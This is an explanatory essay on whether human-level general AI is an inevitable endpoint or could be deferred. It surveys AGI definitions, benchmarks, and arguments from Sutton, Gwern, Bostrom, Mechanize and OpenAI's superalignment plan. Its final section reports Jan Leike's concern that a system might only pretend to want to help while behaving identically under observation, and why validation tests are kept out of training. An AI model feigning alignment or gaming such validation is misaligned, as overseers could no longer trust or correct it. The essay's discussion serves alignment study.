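# Is human-level general AI a necessary endpoint, or can it be deferred in favour of narrower goals?

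## What "human-level general intelligence" and "deferring" it mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an artificial intelligence (AI) system that matches people across most cognitive work. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) traces the phrase to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book. OpenAI's charter states the goal of building AGI, and many people in and around the industry describe AGI as the necessary endpoint of AI development.

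Whether AI development must end in AGI, and whether people could defer AGI and build less general systems in the meantime, depends a good deal on what "AGI", "necessary" and "deferred" mean. People use each term in several ways.

### Narrow and general systems

AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Morris and colleagues class it as superhuman because it outperforms every person at that task, and as narrow because it does nothing else. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a general system. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists computer use, web browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work among the model's strengths. Astra is also a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached.

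There is no sharp line between narrow systems like AlphaFold and more general ones like Astra. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades generality on a scale, with the top grade for a system that can operate across most human cognitive domains.

Autonomy is separate from breadth. A tool AI informs or assists a person, while an agent plans and acts over many steps towards a goal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes "oracles", systems that could answer questions far better than any human without pursuing goals of their own. A developer could therefore limit a system's autonomy without limiting its breadth, or the reverse.

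### Three definitions of AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This is a demanding standard, because the system must act largely on its own and do better than people rather than match them. Morris and colleagues raise two objections. Some abilities that most people would count as intelligence, such as emotional understanding, have no clear price. A system also produces economic value only when it is used, so a law against using it could keep a fully capable machine from qualifying. OpenAI's wording has also varied. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers to systems "generally smarter than humans", without mentioning autonomy or the economy.

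Morris and colleagues, writing from Google DeepMind, replace the single threshold with a grid. One axis is generality, narrow or general. The other is performance, in five levels above "no AI":

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

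The comparison group is adults who have the skill in question, so a test of English writing counts only people literate in English. To be rated at a level, a general system must reach it on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, but not on physical tasks. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 as "Emerging AGI" and found no system at "Competent AGI", the level they think best fits most older definitions. They put OpenAI's labour-replacement standard two levels higher, at "Exceptional". One person may therefore use "AGI" to mean performance at the 50th percentile, and another to mean the 99th.

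*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It uses adapted versions of the tests psychologists give to people to measure ten broad abilities. These abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition based on about a century of statistical work on test results. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

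| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total score doubled in about two years, but the score for storing new memories stayed at zero. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out specialised know-how, and they call their target human-level AI, as opposed to "economy-level" AI. A system could do a large share of paid work and still score below 100 because it cannot remember what its user told it last week. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, describes this definition's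 reference group as unusually precise, but points out that Hendrycks and colleagues do not state whether performance on request is enough or whether the system must also act unprompted. The project's website, also titled *A Definition of AGI*, gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so later models have no official score.

Astra shows how much verdicts can differ between definitions of AGI. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026), by the consultancy Forrester, declares that Astra meets the definition of early AGI that the firm had published 13 months before: effective within a specific domain and under close supervision. But a system that needs close supervision is hardly "highly autonomous", as OpenAI's charter requires. Forrester adds that today's models do not adapt to a user's preferences over months. Hendrycks and colleagues test for a very similar ability under long-term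 memory storage, and a system without it cannot score 100. Forrester is a weak authority on what AGI is, but these comparisons hold as long as its description of Astra is roughly right.

### What "necessary endpoint" can mean

Those who call AGI the necessary endpoint of AI development may be making a technical claim that ordinary progress will eventually produce general systems, whatever anyone intends. Morris and colleagues observe that the concept of AGI includes a prediction of this sort, that AI will become more general until it matches and then exceeds human generality.

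Or they may be making a claim about competition, that every developer could stop but none will because its rivals would carry on. In its charter, OpenAI says it is concerned that late-stage AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to AGI first. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Keeping this promise would remove one competitor, but somebody would still build AGI.

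A third group wants AGI as a means to something else. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* cites faster scientific discovery, higher productivity and help with humanity's most pressing problems, and the usual example is medicine. Some people want AGI to help with safety, including alignment, the work of making an AI system try to do what its developers or users intend. OpenAI's *built for broad benefit* calls alignment a hard research problem and says the company's researchers will need AI systems to test ideas, find mistakes and explore alternatives. This is a reason to build capable research assistants, but it is a reason to build AGI only if nothing less general would do.

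Each of the three claims needs its own evidence, and a person can consistently reject one and accept the others. The technical claim fails if AI can keep improving without becoming general. The competitive claim fails if rivals have an agreement they can check and enforce. The claim about medicine or safety fails if narrower systems can deliver the same benefits.

### What "deferred" can mean

Deferral means choosing not to build systems above some level of generality, autonomy or capability. In the most extreme version, the choice is permanent and nobody ever builds AGI. In a milder version, developers wait until they meet stated conditions, such as showing that they control the system, and those conditions have to be measurable.

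A cap sets a level of capability that AI may not exceed. Its practical appeal is that developers remain free to improve everything below that level. A cap with no expiry date amounts to a permanent ban on whatever lies above it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues for preventing the development of AGI and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people across most cognitive work) and building other things instead. Its scale starts with narrow, controllable tools, followed by general-purpose AI at the level of an average person, then at the level of an expert but with limited autonomy. At the top is "full" AGI, which autonomously performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level.

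Withholding a product is different from deferring its development. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI abandoned the planned rollout of a successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. The company had already built the model.

### Where systems stand in late 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public and reports that humans can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

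The gap comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. OpenAI had argued for such features in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. Before launch, ARC Prize had expected this measure to keep separating people from machines.

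ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it does not claim that Astra qualifies. Unlike most situations in life, the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a different measure. It times skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's "50% time horizon" is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the trend in the original chart at a doubling every four months, or eightfold growth in a year.

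In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that the new suite includes far longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models did worse on those that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

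Two reanalyses have tested the reliability of METR's time horizons. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. It finds that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the blogger ErnestScribbler, allows for uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, a reported horizon of ten hours could really be as short as a little over four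 hours or as long as 23.

Naam makes a more basic complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed are tidier than real work, he argues, and data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on the research people do there. The gap is growing every month. He has little comparable data from Anthropic. The trend is therefore better evidence that systems are improving fast than that they can do any particular job.

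### Whether human level has already arrived

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues, answers yes. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes its conclusion that, "by reasonable standards", generally intelligent artificial systems exist. Chen and colleagues ask readers to clear up confusions about the concept and judge machines by the standards they apply to people. Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* reproduces some of their evidence. In a Turing test, where a judge converses in text and guesses who is human, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a person 73% of the time, more often than they correctly identified the actual people. Language models have also achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad and proposed scientific hypotheses that later experiments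 confirmed.

One reply is that it is unfair to compare a mind and a language model only by their outputs, because similar outputs need not mean the same thing in both cases. Human intelligence is the natural phenomenon from which people formed the concept of intelligence, and nobody fully understands how it works, whereas engineers built the language model and know that it basically works by statistically predicting the next piece of text.

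This may well be right as an account of what intelligence is, but it has less force on the question of deferral, which turns on what a system can do to or for people. Morris and colleagues define AGI by capabilities rather than inner processes for much the same reason. The low scores that Hendrycks and colleagues found are harder for Chen and colleagues to set aside, because they also concern capabilities. A person who could form no new lasting memories would still be intelligent, but most employers would not consider that person a general replacement for their staff.

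In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there" on AGI, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. One candidate is a list of ten very different tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality. The AGI Society also cautions against combining the achievements of different systems, since that month's proposed proof of a famous problem in mathematics came from a stronger internal OpenAI model, not Astra.

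Whether any system meets the standard for AGI in OpenAI's charter is unsettled at best, because no public evidence shows that one does. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of professional work. Systems qualified as "Emerging AGI" years ago. Much of the disagreement is over which of these standards should count as AGI, and some researchers deny that AGI is a milestone at all.

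### What is left to defer

If Chen and colleagues are right, nobody can defer AGI as they define it. Three decisions would remain, and the case for or against waiting can be restated for each.

Greater autonomy comes closest to something that can still be deferred. Companies can widen or narrow what a model may do without a person's approval, and *Keep the Future Human* lists no current example of what it calls "full" AGI, which would work autonomously across nearly all tasks.

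The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with no human intervention. No system has done this, but AI already speeds up the work. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and reported on 5 November 2026 that scores for the company's models had been rising since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Human researchers remained in charge and used the models mainly as assistants. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI but calls that figure very uncertain. The index behind these numbers covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the gain. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most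 useful, so outsiders cannot verify much of the finding.

Most people assumed superintelligence was the furthest off until November, when an Anthropic mathematician announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered that no machine yet drives a car unaided in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in about 20 hours (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026). A reader objected that the 17-year-old had also had 17 years of training. Neither Musk nor LeCun appealed to an agreed threshold, because there is none, and a rule that banned "superintelligence" without naming a test would leave developers and regulators to repeat the same argument.

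## The view that AI development leads to general intelligence whatever anyone intends

People who think AI development must end in AGI argue that computation gets cheaper every year, and that learning methods that can use more of it overtake systems built by hand. They also argue that systems that act on their own beat systems that only advise, because people are slow and expensive. A company or country that refuses to build such systems then loses ground to one that does. On this view, even if most developers would rather stop at useful narrow tools, someone will go further, and someone will eventually build whatever is technically possible.

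Each step has a well-known essay behind it, and each contains a good deal of truth. The trouble is mostly in the joins.

### From general methods to general systems

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation end up the most effective, by a large margin. He attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, in which case the best way to improve a program is to build in human expertise. But within a few years far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it perform better.

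Sutton's first example is chess. The program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to use human understanding of the game. Sutton writes that these researchers were "not good losers". His other examples are Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

Sutton's four examples are all narrow tasks. The program that beat Kasparov could only play chess, so a general method can produce a narrow system. To conclude that general methods lead to general systems, one must also assume that one system trained on many tasks works better or costs less than many systems trained on one task each. A defender can reasonably answer that language models have shown this since Sutton wrote, because a single model now writes software, answers medical questions and searches the web. But that is a finding about price and performance,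 and it could differ between fields.

Sutton also writes that massively more computation "inevitably becomes available". This is a forecast about an industry in which chips get cheaper because companies spend heavily on factories and research. If a government limited the computation used in training, it would remove the condition that Sutton's lesson depends on, but it would not show that the lesson is wrong.

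Defenders have a good reply, that falling costs weaken such a limit over time. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and the price of computation halves every two years. The same run costs about $31 million after ten years and just under $1 million after twenty. Only a handful of companies could break the limit at the start, but thousands could by then. This is a serious problem for a permanent ban but a much smaller one for a five-year pause, at the end of which the run would still cost about $177 million.

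### The last human hour

Sutton's essay is about how systems learn, whereas *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, is about what they should be allowed to do. Gwern argues against Holden Karnofsky's proposal that advanced AI should work like Google Maps, which suggests routes and leaves the driving to a person. Gwern's first argument is economic. People want to reach their destination rather than receive excellent advice on how to get there, and requiring a person to approve every step slows everything down.

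The second point rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a whole process gains when one part of it speeds up. If a part takes up a fraction *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Take a ten-hour job in which a specialised tool does nine hours and a person does one:

| Speed of the tool | Tool's time | Person's time | Total | Overall speed-up | Person's share of the total |
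|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As at present | 9 hours | 1 hour | 10 hours | 1× | 10% |
| 3 times faster | 3 hours | 1 hour | 4 hours | 2.5× | 25% |
| 9 times faster | 1 hour | 1 hour | 2 hours | 5× | 50% |
| 90 times faster | 6 minutes | 1 hour | 66 minutes | 9.1× | 91% |
| Infinitely fast | none | 1 hour | 1 hour | 10× | 100% |

However good the tool becomes, the job never goes more than ten times faster, because the person's part still takes an hour. The benefit of automating that hour grows as the tool improves. At the start it would save a tenth of the time. Once the tool is 90 times faster, a program that did the person's part in six minutes would cut the job from 66 minutes to 12. Gwern concludes that the gain may justify replacing the person with an AI that is worse in many other respects. He gives the example of a high-frequency trading firm. If a human supervisor accounts for half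 the delay in each decision, the firm can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now, which he calls a crippling disadvantage.

The arithmetic is correct and shows that there is a reward for automating the last hour, but the size of that reward depends on facts about the job that the formula leaves out. Amdahl's law concerns the time one job takes. A firm that mainly wants more jobs done can put ten people beside ten copies of an instant tool and finish ten jobs an hour. It would still like to save the hour's wages it pays for each job, but wages are an ordinary business cost. The harm from delay also varies by job. A trader who is a fraction of a second late may lose the whole profit, while a firm of bridge designers can usually be an hour late without losing anything.

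What the person does in that hour also matters. If she copies figures from one program into another, a second narrow tool can do it, so AGI isn't needed. If she is a doctor examining the patient, or an engineer who signs the plans and is liable if they are wrong, removing her removes part of what the customer is paying for. If she spends the hour waiting for cells to grow in a dish, an AGI would have to wait just as long, so Amdahl's law limits what general intelligence can add just as it limits what a tool can add.

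Gwern writes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs" despite the incentives, though "the pressure will always be there". People who cite the essay as proof that tool AIs are hopeless tend to leave out the first half of this fairly modest conclusion.

His stronger answer to those who want to keep a person in charge is that the person eventually stops contributing. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s the players mostly picked among the programs' suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. A supervisor who adds only errors is no safeguard, and something similar could happen in any field where the AI's judgment is better than the supervisor's.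 Chess is an easy case, however, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. In most work, part of a supervisor's job is to notice that the system is pursuing the wrong aim. The programs that made people redundant in chess were also entirely narrow.

That last fact exposes a gap in the economic argument, which favours autonomy rather than breadth. To support breadth, Gwern quotes *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argues that the tasks in a modern economy are so numerous and varied that nobody could write special-purpose software for all of them, and that many would change before the programmers had finished. Software that could learn new tasks by itself would have a great advantage.

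This is probably the best argument for generality, but it assumes that special-purpose software stays expensive. Sutton's lesson gives reason to doubt this, since a general learning method can produce narrow systems with little hand-building. Gwern himself imagines a service that automatically designs a suitable neural network for a data set that a customer uploads. But a service able to design a good system for any task would itself be rather general, so developers who avoided building AGI as a product might still end up with something close to it as the tool that makes their products.

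### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

Gwern's second main argument is that agents will beat tools even at answering questions, because an agent can choose what to learn next. As a toy example, suppose every number between 0 and 1 is labelled "no" below an unknown threshold and "yes" above it. A learner given labelled numbers at random needs roughly 100 to locate the threshold to within 1%, while one that chooses which numbers to ask about can halve the remaining range each time and needs seven. For an accuracy of 0.1%, the figures are about 1,000 and ten.

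The same thing happens outside toy problems. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by learning to predict moves in human games, then superhuman level by playing against itself, where it met positions absent from the human games in its data. According to a researcher on the project, YouTube got its largest single-launch improvement in two years when its recommendation system began to learn from the later effects of its recommendations, instead of only predicting the next video a viewer would watch.

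Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose to do nothing but answer questions, so every tool is a special case of an agent. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help. Under that assumption the proof works, but only for performance. Some buyers choose a tool because it cannot do anything unasked, and an agent that could act but is only answering questions does not give them the same assurance.

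A bigger weakness is that Gwern uses the word "action" so broadly that it includes a network's choice of which part of an image to examine, how long to compute, and which examples to train on. A program can make all these choices and still affect the world only through a report that a person reads. AlphaGo's self-play affected nothing beyond a simulated board. Most of his technical evidence therefore supports letting systems direct their own learning, and a developer could allow that while refusing them access to bank accounts and power stations.

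Gwern would reply that tools cannot be reliably separated from agents. Google Maps, the standard example of a tool, very probably runs constant experiments on its users, and its directions change the traffic that it then measures, so he wonders whether it has become a large agent with a hidden goal. GPT-3, an early language model that learned only to predict text, could imitate agents because agents had written the text. He is right that training a system on prediction does not guarantee that it will be a tool. Limits on autonomy therefore need testing and upkeep, and some developers will not do that work.

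Others also argue that AI tools tend to become agents. *Tools want to become agents* argues that if a tool must find the best plan within its owner's resources, that plan will often be to put the AI itself to work, because the AI is the most powerful of those resources. The owner can still reject the plan or ask for one that leaves the AI out. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training a system to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whether or not its engineers want that. It adds that the companies do want it, because their users do.

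Gwern's essay has held up very well as a forecast of the industry's direction. GPT-6 Astra can operate a computer, which makes it far more of an agent than Google Maps. But companies choose to build agents for paying customers, and liability rules or a change in what customers will accept could lead them to choose differently.

### What "eventually" leaves open

The broadest claim in this debate is the technological completion conjecture, which Bostrom (2009) proposes in *The Future of Humanity*. It holds that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He compares research to pouring sand into a box. Where people pour determines which piles rise first, but if they keep pouring, the box fills up.

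Bostrom offers this as a conjecture and gives two ways it could be false. Some technology might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort would produce it. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continues.

The conjecture gives no date, so it would be true whether AGI arrived next year or in the year 3000. Bostrom says that the order in which technologies arrive may matter a great deal, and that obtaining a capability does not mean anyone will use it. In a shorter essay with the same title, he asks people who doubt such developments whether they doubt "ultimate feasibility" or only the timescale, and whether they would still doubt them given fifty, two hundred or ten thousand years. These are good questions for someone who thinks AGI is impossible, but they are no argument against someone who thinks it is possible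 and wants thirty years to prepare.

Bostrom's conjecture predicts that somebody will eventually build AGI even under a permanent ban on AGI alone, because the rest of science would continue and his condition would still hold. But a ban that lasted forever would be an instance of the second way in which he says the conjecture could be false. Anyone who cites the conjecture to show that a permanent ban must fail is therefore already assuming that no such ban could last.

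The mechanism Bostrom describes does count against a ban, because progress in neighbouring fields can make a neglected technology so easy that a tiny effort is enough to finish it. The falling cost of computation is one example of this. A permanent ban would therefore have to get stricter over the decades. The sand analogy makes such a ban look hopeless because nobody in it is trying to keep a corner of the box empty.

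Bostrom is also more careful about competition than many who borrow from him. In the shorter essay, he writes that in the past, a country whose policies stopped growth would fall behind others, which could then invade it or force it to reform. He contrasts this with a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker, which would have no outside competitor. So on his account, the pressure comes from how political power is divided. A singleton is a frightening remedy, but an agreement among the few countries able to train frontier models would require far less than a world government. Whether such an agreement could work depends on politics and inspection.

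### Simultaneous invention

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the boldest version of the case in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and they call the choice between AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them a false one. They compare humanity to a stream that runs down to the valley floor despite any barriers people put in its way. This is technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a path of its own and society follows.

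Their main evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at the same time. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day. The Aztecs and the Spanish, though isolated from each other, both had irrigation, street grids, currency and standing armies. The writer Kevin Kelly (2010) had earlier considered the same pattern and asked whether much the same inventions would appear in much the same order if history ran again.

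Scholars disagree about how common simultaneous invention is. The legal scholar Mark Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, reports that in surveys of hundreds of significant technologies, two or more teams had independently developed almost all of them at nearly the same time. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, points out that lists of famous cases show only that such coincidences happen, so he looks for studies that count all the ideas in a field, including those nobody duplicated. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to their current project, which implies a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project. In structural biology the figure was 2.9% of proteins.

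Clancy then estimates the chance that an idea would stay unpublished if a researcher dropped it. If someone else has a 2% to 3% chance of publishing it in any year, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is 54% to 67% (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). An example from the Cold War gives this some support. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck for 20 years on a problem that no American could help him with, and found that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on similar problems.

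For AGI, though, Lemley's figures are the better guide. Clancy himself says that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, and few ideas have had more advance publicity than AGI. The evidence from simultaneous invention is quite strong that if one laboratory gave up AGI, others would carry on, so persuading a single company to stop is unlikely to prevent it.

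The near-tie between Bell and Gray is much weaker evidence that everyone together could not stop or wait. They worked in the same country, for the same market, under a patent system that rewarded whoever came first. Their near-tie shows what happens when two able people face the same rewards. A government ban on telephones would have changed the rewards for both of them at once.

The pattern also doesn't show that delays must be short. A study quoted by the blog (Roughly) Daily estimated how long major inventions took to appear after they became possible. Thirty took more than a century, and 29 of those date from before 1900. Of the 60 inventions made after 1900, three-quarters took ten years or less and none took more than 50. In a recent example from Barnett and colleagues, enough computing power to train GPT-4 existed from about 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022. The delays have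 shrunk, which favours the determinists. But a list of inventions leaves out things that people could have built and never did, which would have the longest delays.

Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* is the most detailed reply to Mechanize. Drago also has a commercial interest, as co-founder of a company that builds AI to assist workers. His best counterexample is the wheel. The peoples of ancient Mexico and Central America put wheels on children's toys, and the Maya built a road more than sixty miles long, yet nobody there made a cart. Some historians blame the lack of draught animals, but a wheelbarrow doesn't need any. Drago answers the objection that Mexico has plenty of wheels today by arguing that a theory which allows any length of delay is unfalsifiable.

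That is a fair objection to the claim that technologies arrive in a fixed order as soon as they become possible, but it is weaker against the claim about competition. A society whose rivals had no wheeled vehicles could do without carts for centuries, until the Spanish brought them. The example suggests that people can leave a useful technology unused for a very long time if nobody they have to deal with is using it.

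Drago also notices that Barnett and colleagues narrow their thesis partway through. They begin by claiming that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order". They then explain that governments have been able to hold back nuclear power because a technology is easy to restrain when a cheap substitute exists. They set human cloning aside because it would take decades to give anyone an advantage. Their remaining claim covers only technologies that give quick, overwhelming and irreplaceable advantages, and even for such a technology they allow that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible".

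The narrower thesis is more plausible, but it makes the inevitability of AGI depend on whether less general AI is a good enough substitute. Barnett and colleagues think it is not. For example, a worker with a vacuum cleaner can clean only the room she is in, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms. This is a good reason to expect cleaning robots, but they are not AGI, and a large collection of specialised machines might in principle automate most jobs without any of them being general. To rule this out, Barnett and colleagues would need something like Bostrom's argument about the variety of tasks.

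Barnett and colleagues also say that "hard physical constraints combined with unavoidable economic incentives" have already fixed the course of civilisation. Physical constraints determine which technologies must come before others. Nobody could make a telescope before learning to grind lenses, for example. This limits how early a technology can appear, but not how late. AGI is therefore unavoidable only if economic incentives ensure that someone builds it, and those incentives depend on taxes, liability, public opinion and what rivals are doing. Barnett and colleagues warn that any nation that declines to adopt AI will quickly fall far behind the rest of the world, but this assumes that the rest of the world has adopted it.

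Mechanize could believe automation is inevitable and still recruit people to bring it about, just as someone who is sure a railway is coming can still want to build it first and own the shares. Drago is therefore wrong to object that the company would have no need to recruit if it really believed this. Barnett and colleagues say openly that the remaining choice is whether to hasten the change or leave it to others. They urge readers to hasten it because full automation could bring cures that lengthen billions of lives, advice that makes sense only if people can affect when automation arrives.

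## The view that the goal is alignment methods, not human-level intelligence

Some people who build advanced AI say their goal is to find reliable alignment methods, rather than to reach human-level intelligence for its own sake. They want a human-level system mainly because it could help find those methods.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set out the best-known such plan. The company aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had already secured. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, would lead the work. The usual alignment technique was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. RLHF works only while people can tell good answers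 from bad, and OpenAI expected that they would not be able to do this reliably for systems much smarter than themselves. It therefore proposed to build a "roughly human-level" automated alignment researcher, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to work out how to align superintelligence.

If alignment methods are the goal, AGI isn't the endpoint of AI development, even for some of the people building something close to it. But they may still have no reason to wait, because their plan can't start without a very capable system.

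### Handing over the work task by task

In Daniel Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike called the automated researcher an "instrumental goal", wanted only as a means of aligning superintelligence. He used "human-level" loosely, because AI systems are far better than people at some things and worse at others. When Filan asked whether AI would replace employees one by one, Leike said he imagined it taking over one type of task after another, while people concentrated on the rest.

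He sorted the tasks into two groups. He expected the industry to automate the ordinary machine-learning engineering anyway, such as writing and running the code for an experiment. His team's job was to automate the alignment tasks, such as deciding which experiments would improve human oversight of AI, or what to do after finishing a paper.

Leike wanted to hand over 99% or 99.9% of the tasks to AI. By Amdahl's law, research could speed up by a factor of up to 100 if AI took over 99% of the working time, and up to 1,000 at 99.9%. Almost all of the gain therefore comes from the last few tasks, which are likely to be the hardest to hand over.

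Leike thought a system could do all this without pursuing long-term goals of its own. A model could read a paper and suggest the next experiment, a task that spans a few thousand words, and people could combine many such tasks. Filan replied that choosing the next experiment well requires keeping the whole project in mind. Leike proposed describing the project in the model's instructions and having a person judge each suggestion right away, instead of rewarding the model years later if the project succeeds. He admitted that nobody knew whether training on separate steps could compete with training on final results.

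Leike was willing to accept a less capable system in exchange for one he could trust. The lost capability is called an alignment tax. A commercial chatbot with a high alignment tax would lose customers to competitors, but the automated researcher "doesn't have to compete in the market", Leike said. It only has to be useful to the people who run it, and their alternative is to hire more humans, which is slow.

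This is a good argument about capability and money. If the trustworthy version needs ten times as much computation for each result, a rich company can pay for it. The argument is weaker about time, because if the trustworthy version takes two years longer to build, rivals' models also improve during those years, and the alignment method may arrive after the system that needed it. Inside the company, the automated researcher also competes for chips with product teams, who can always say what the same chips would earn from customers.

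### Keeping the test out of the training

In a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leike said the basic problem is to distinguish a system that wants to help from one that only pretends to, when both behave identically under observation.

He therefore divided alignment methods into training methods, which make a system better aligned, and validation methods, which developers use to judge how far to trust it. Developers must not train a system on their validation methods, because passing them would then no longer be good evidence that the system can be trusted.

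Training could use scalable oversight, a set of techniques in which AI helps people judge difficult work. For example, one model writes a program, another points out a possible bug, and a person checks whether the bug is real. This works only if evaluating work is easier than producing it, as Leike believes. Interpretability, which examines what happens inside a model, could serve as validation if it found signs of a hidden plan.

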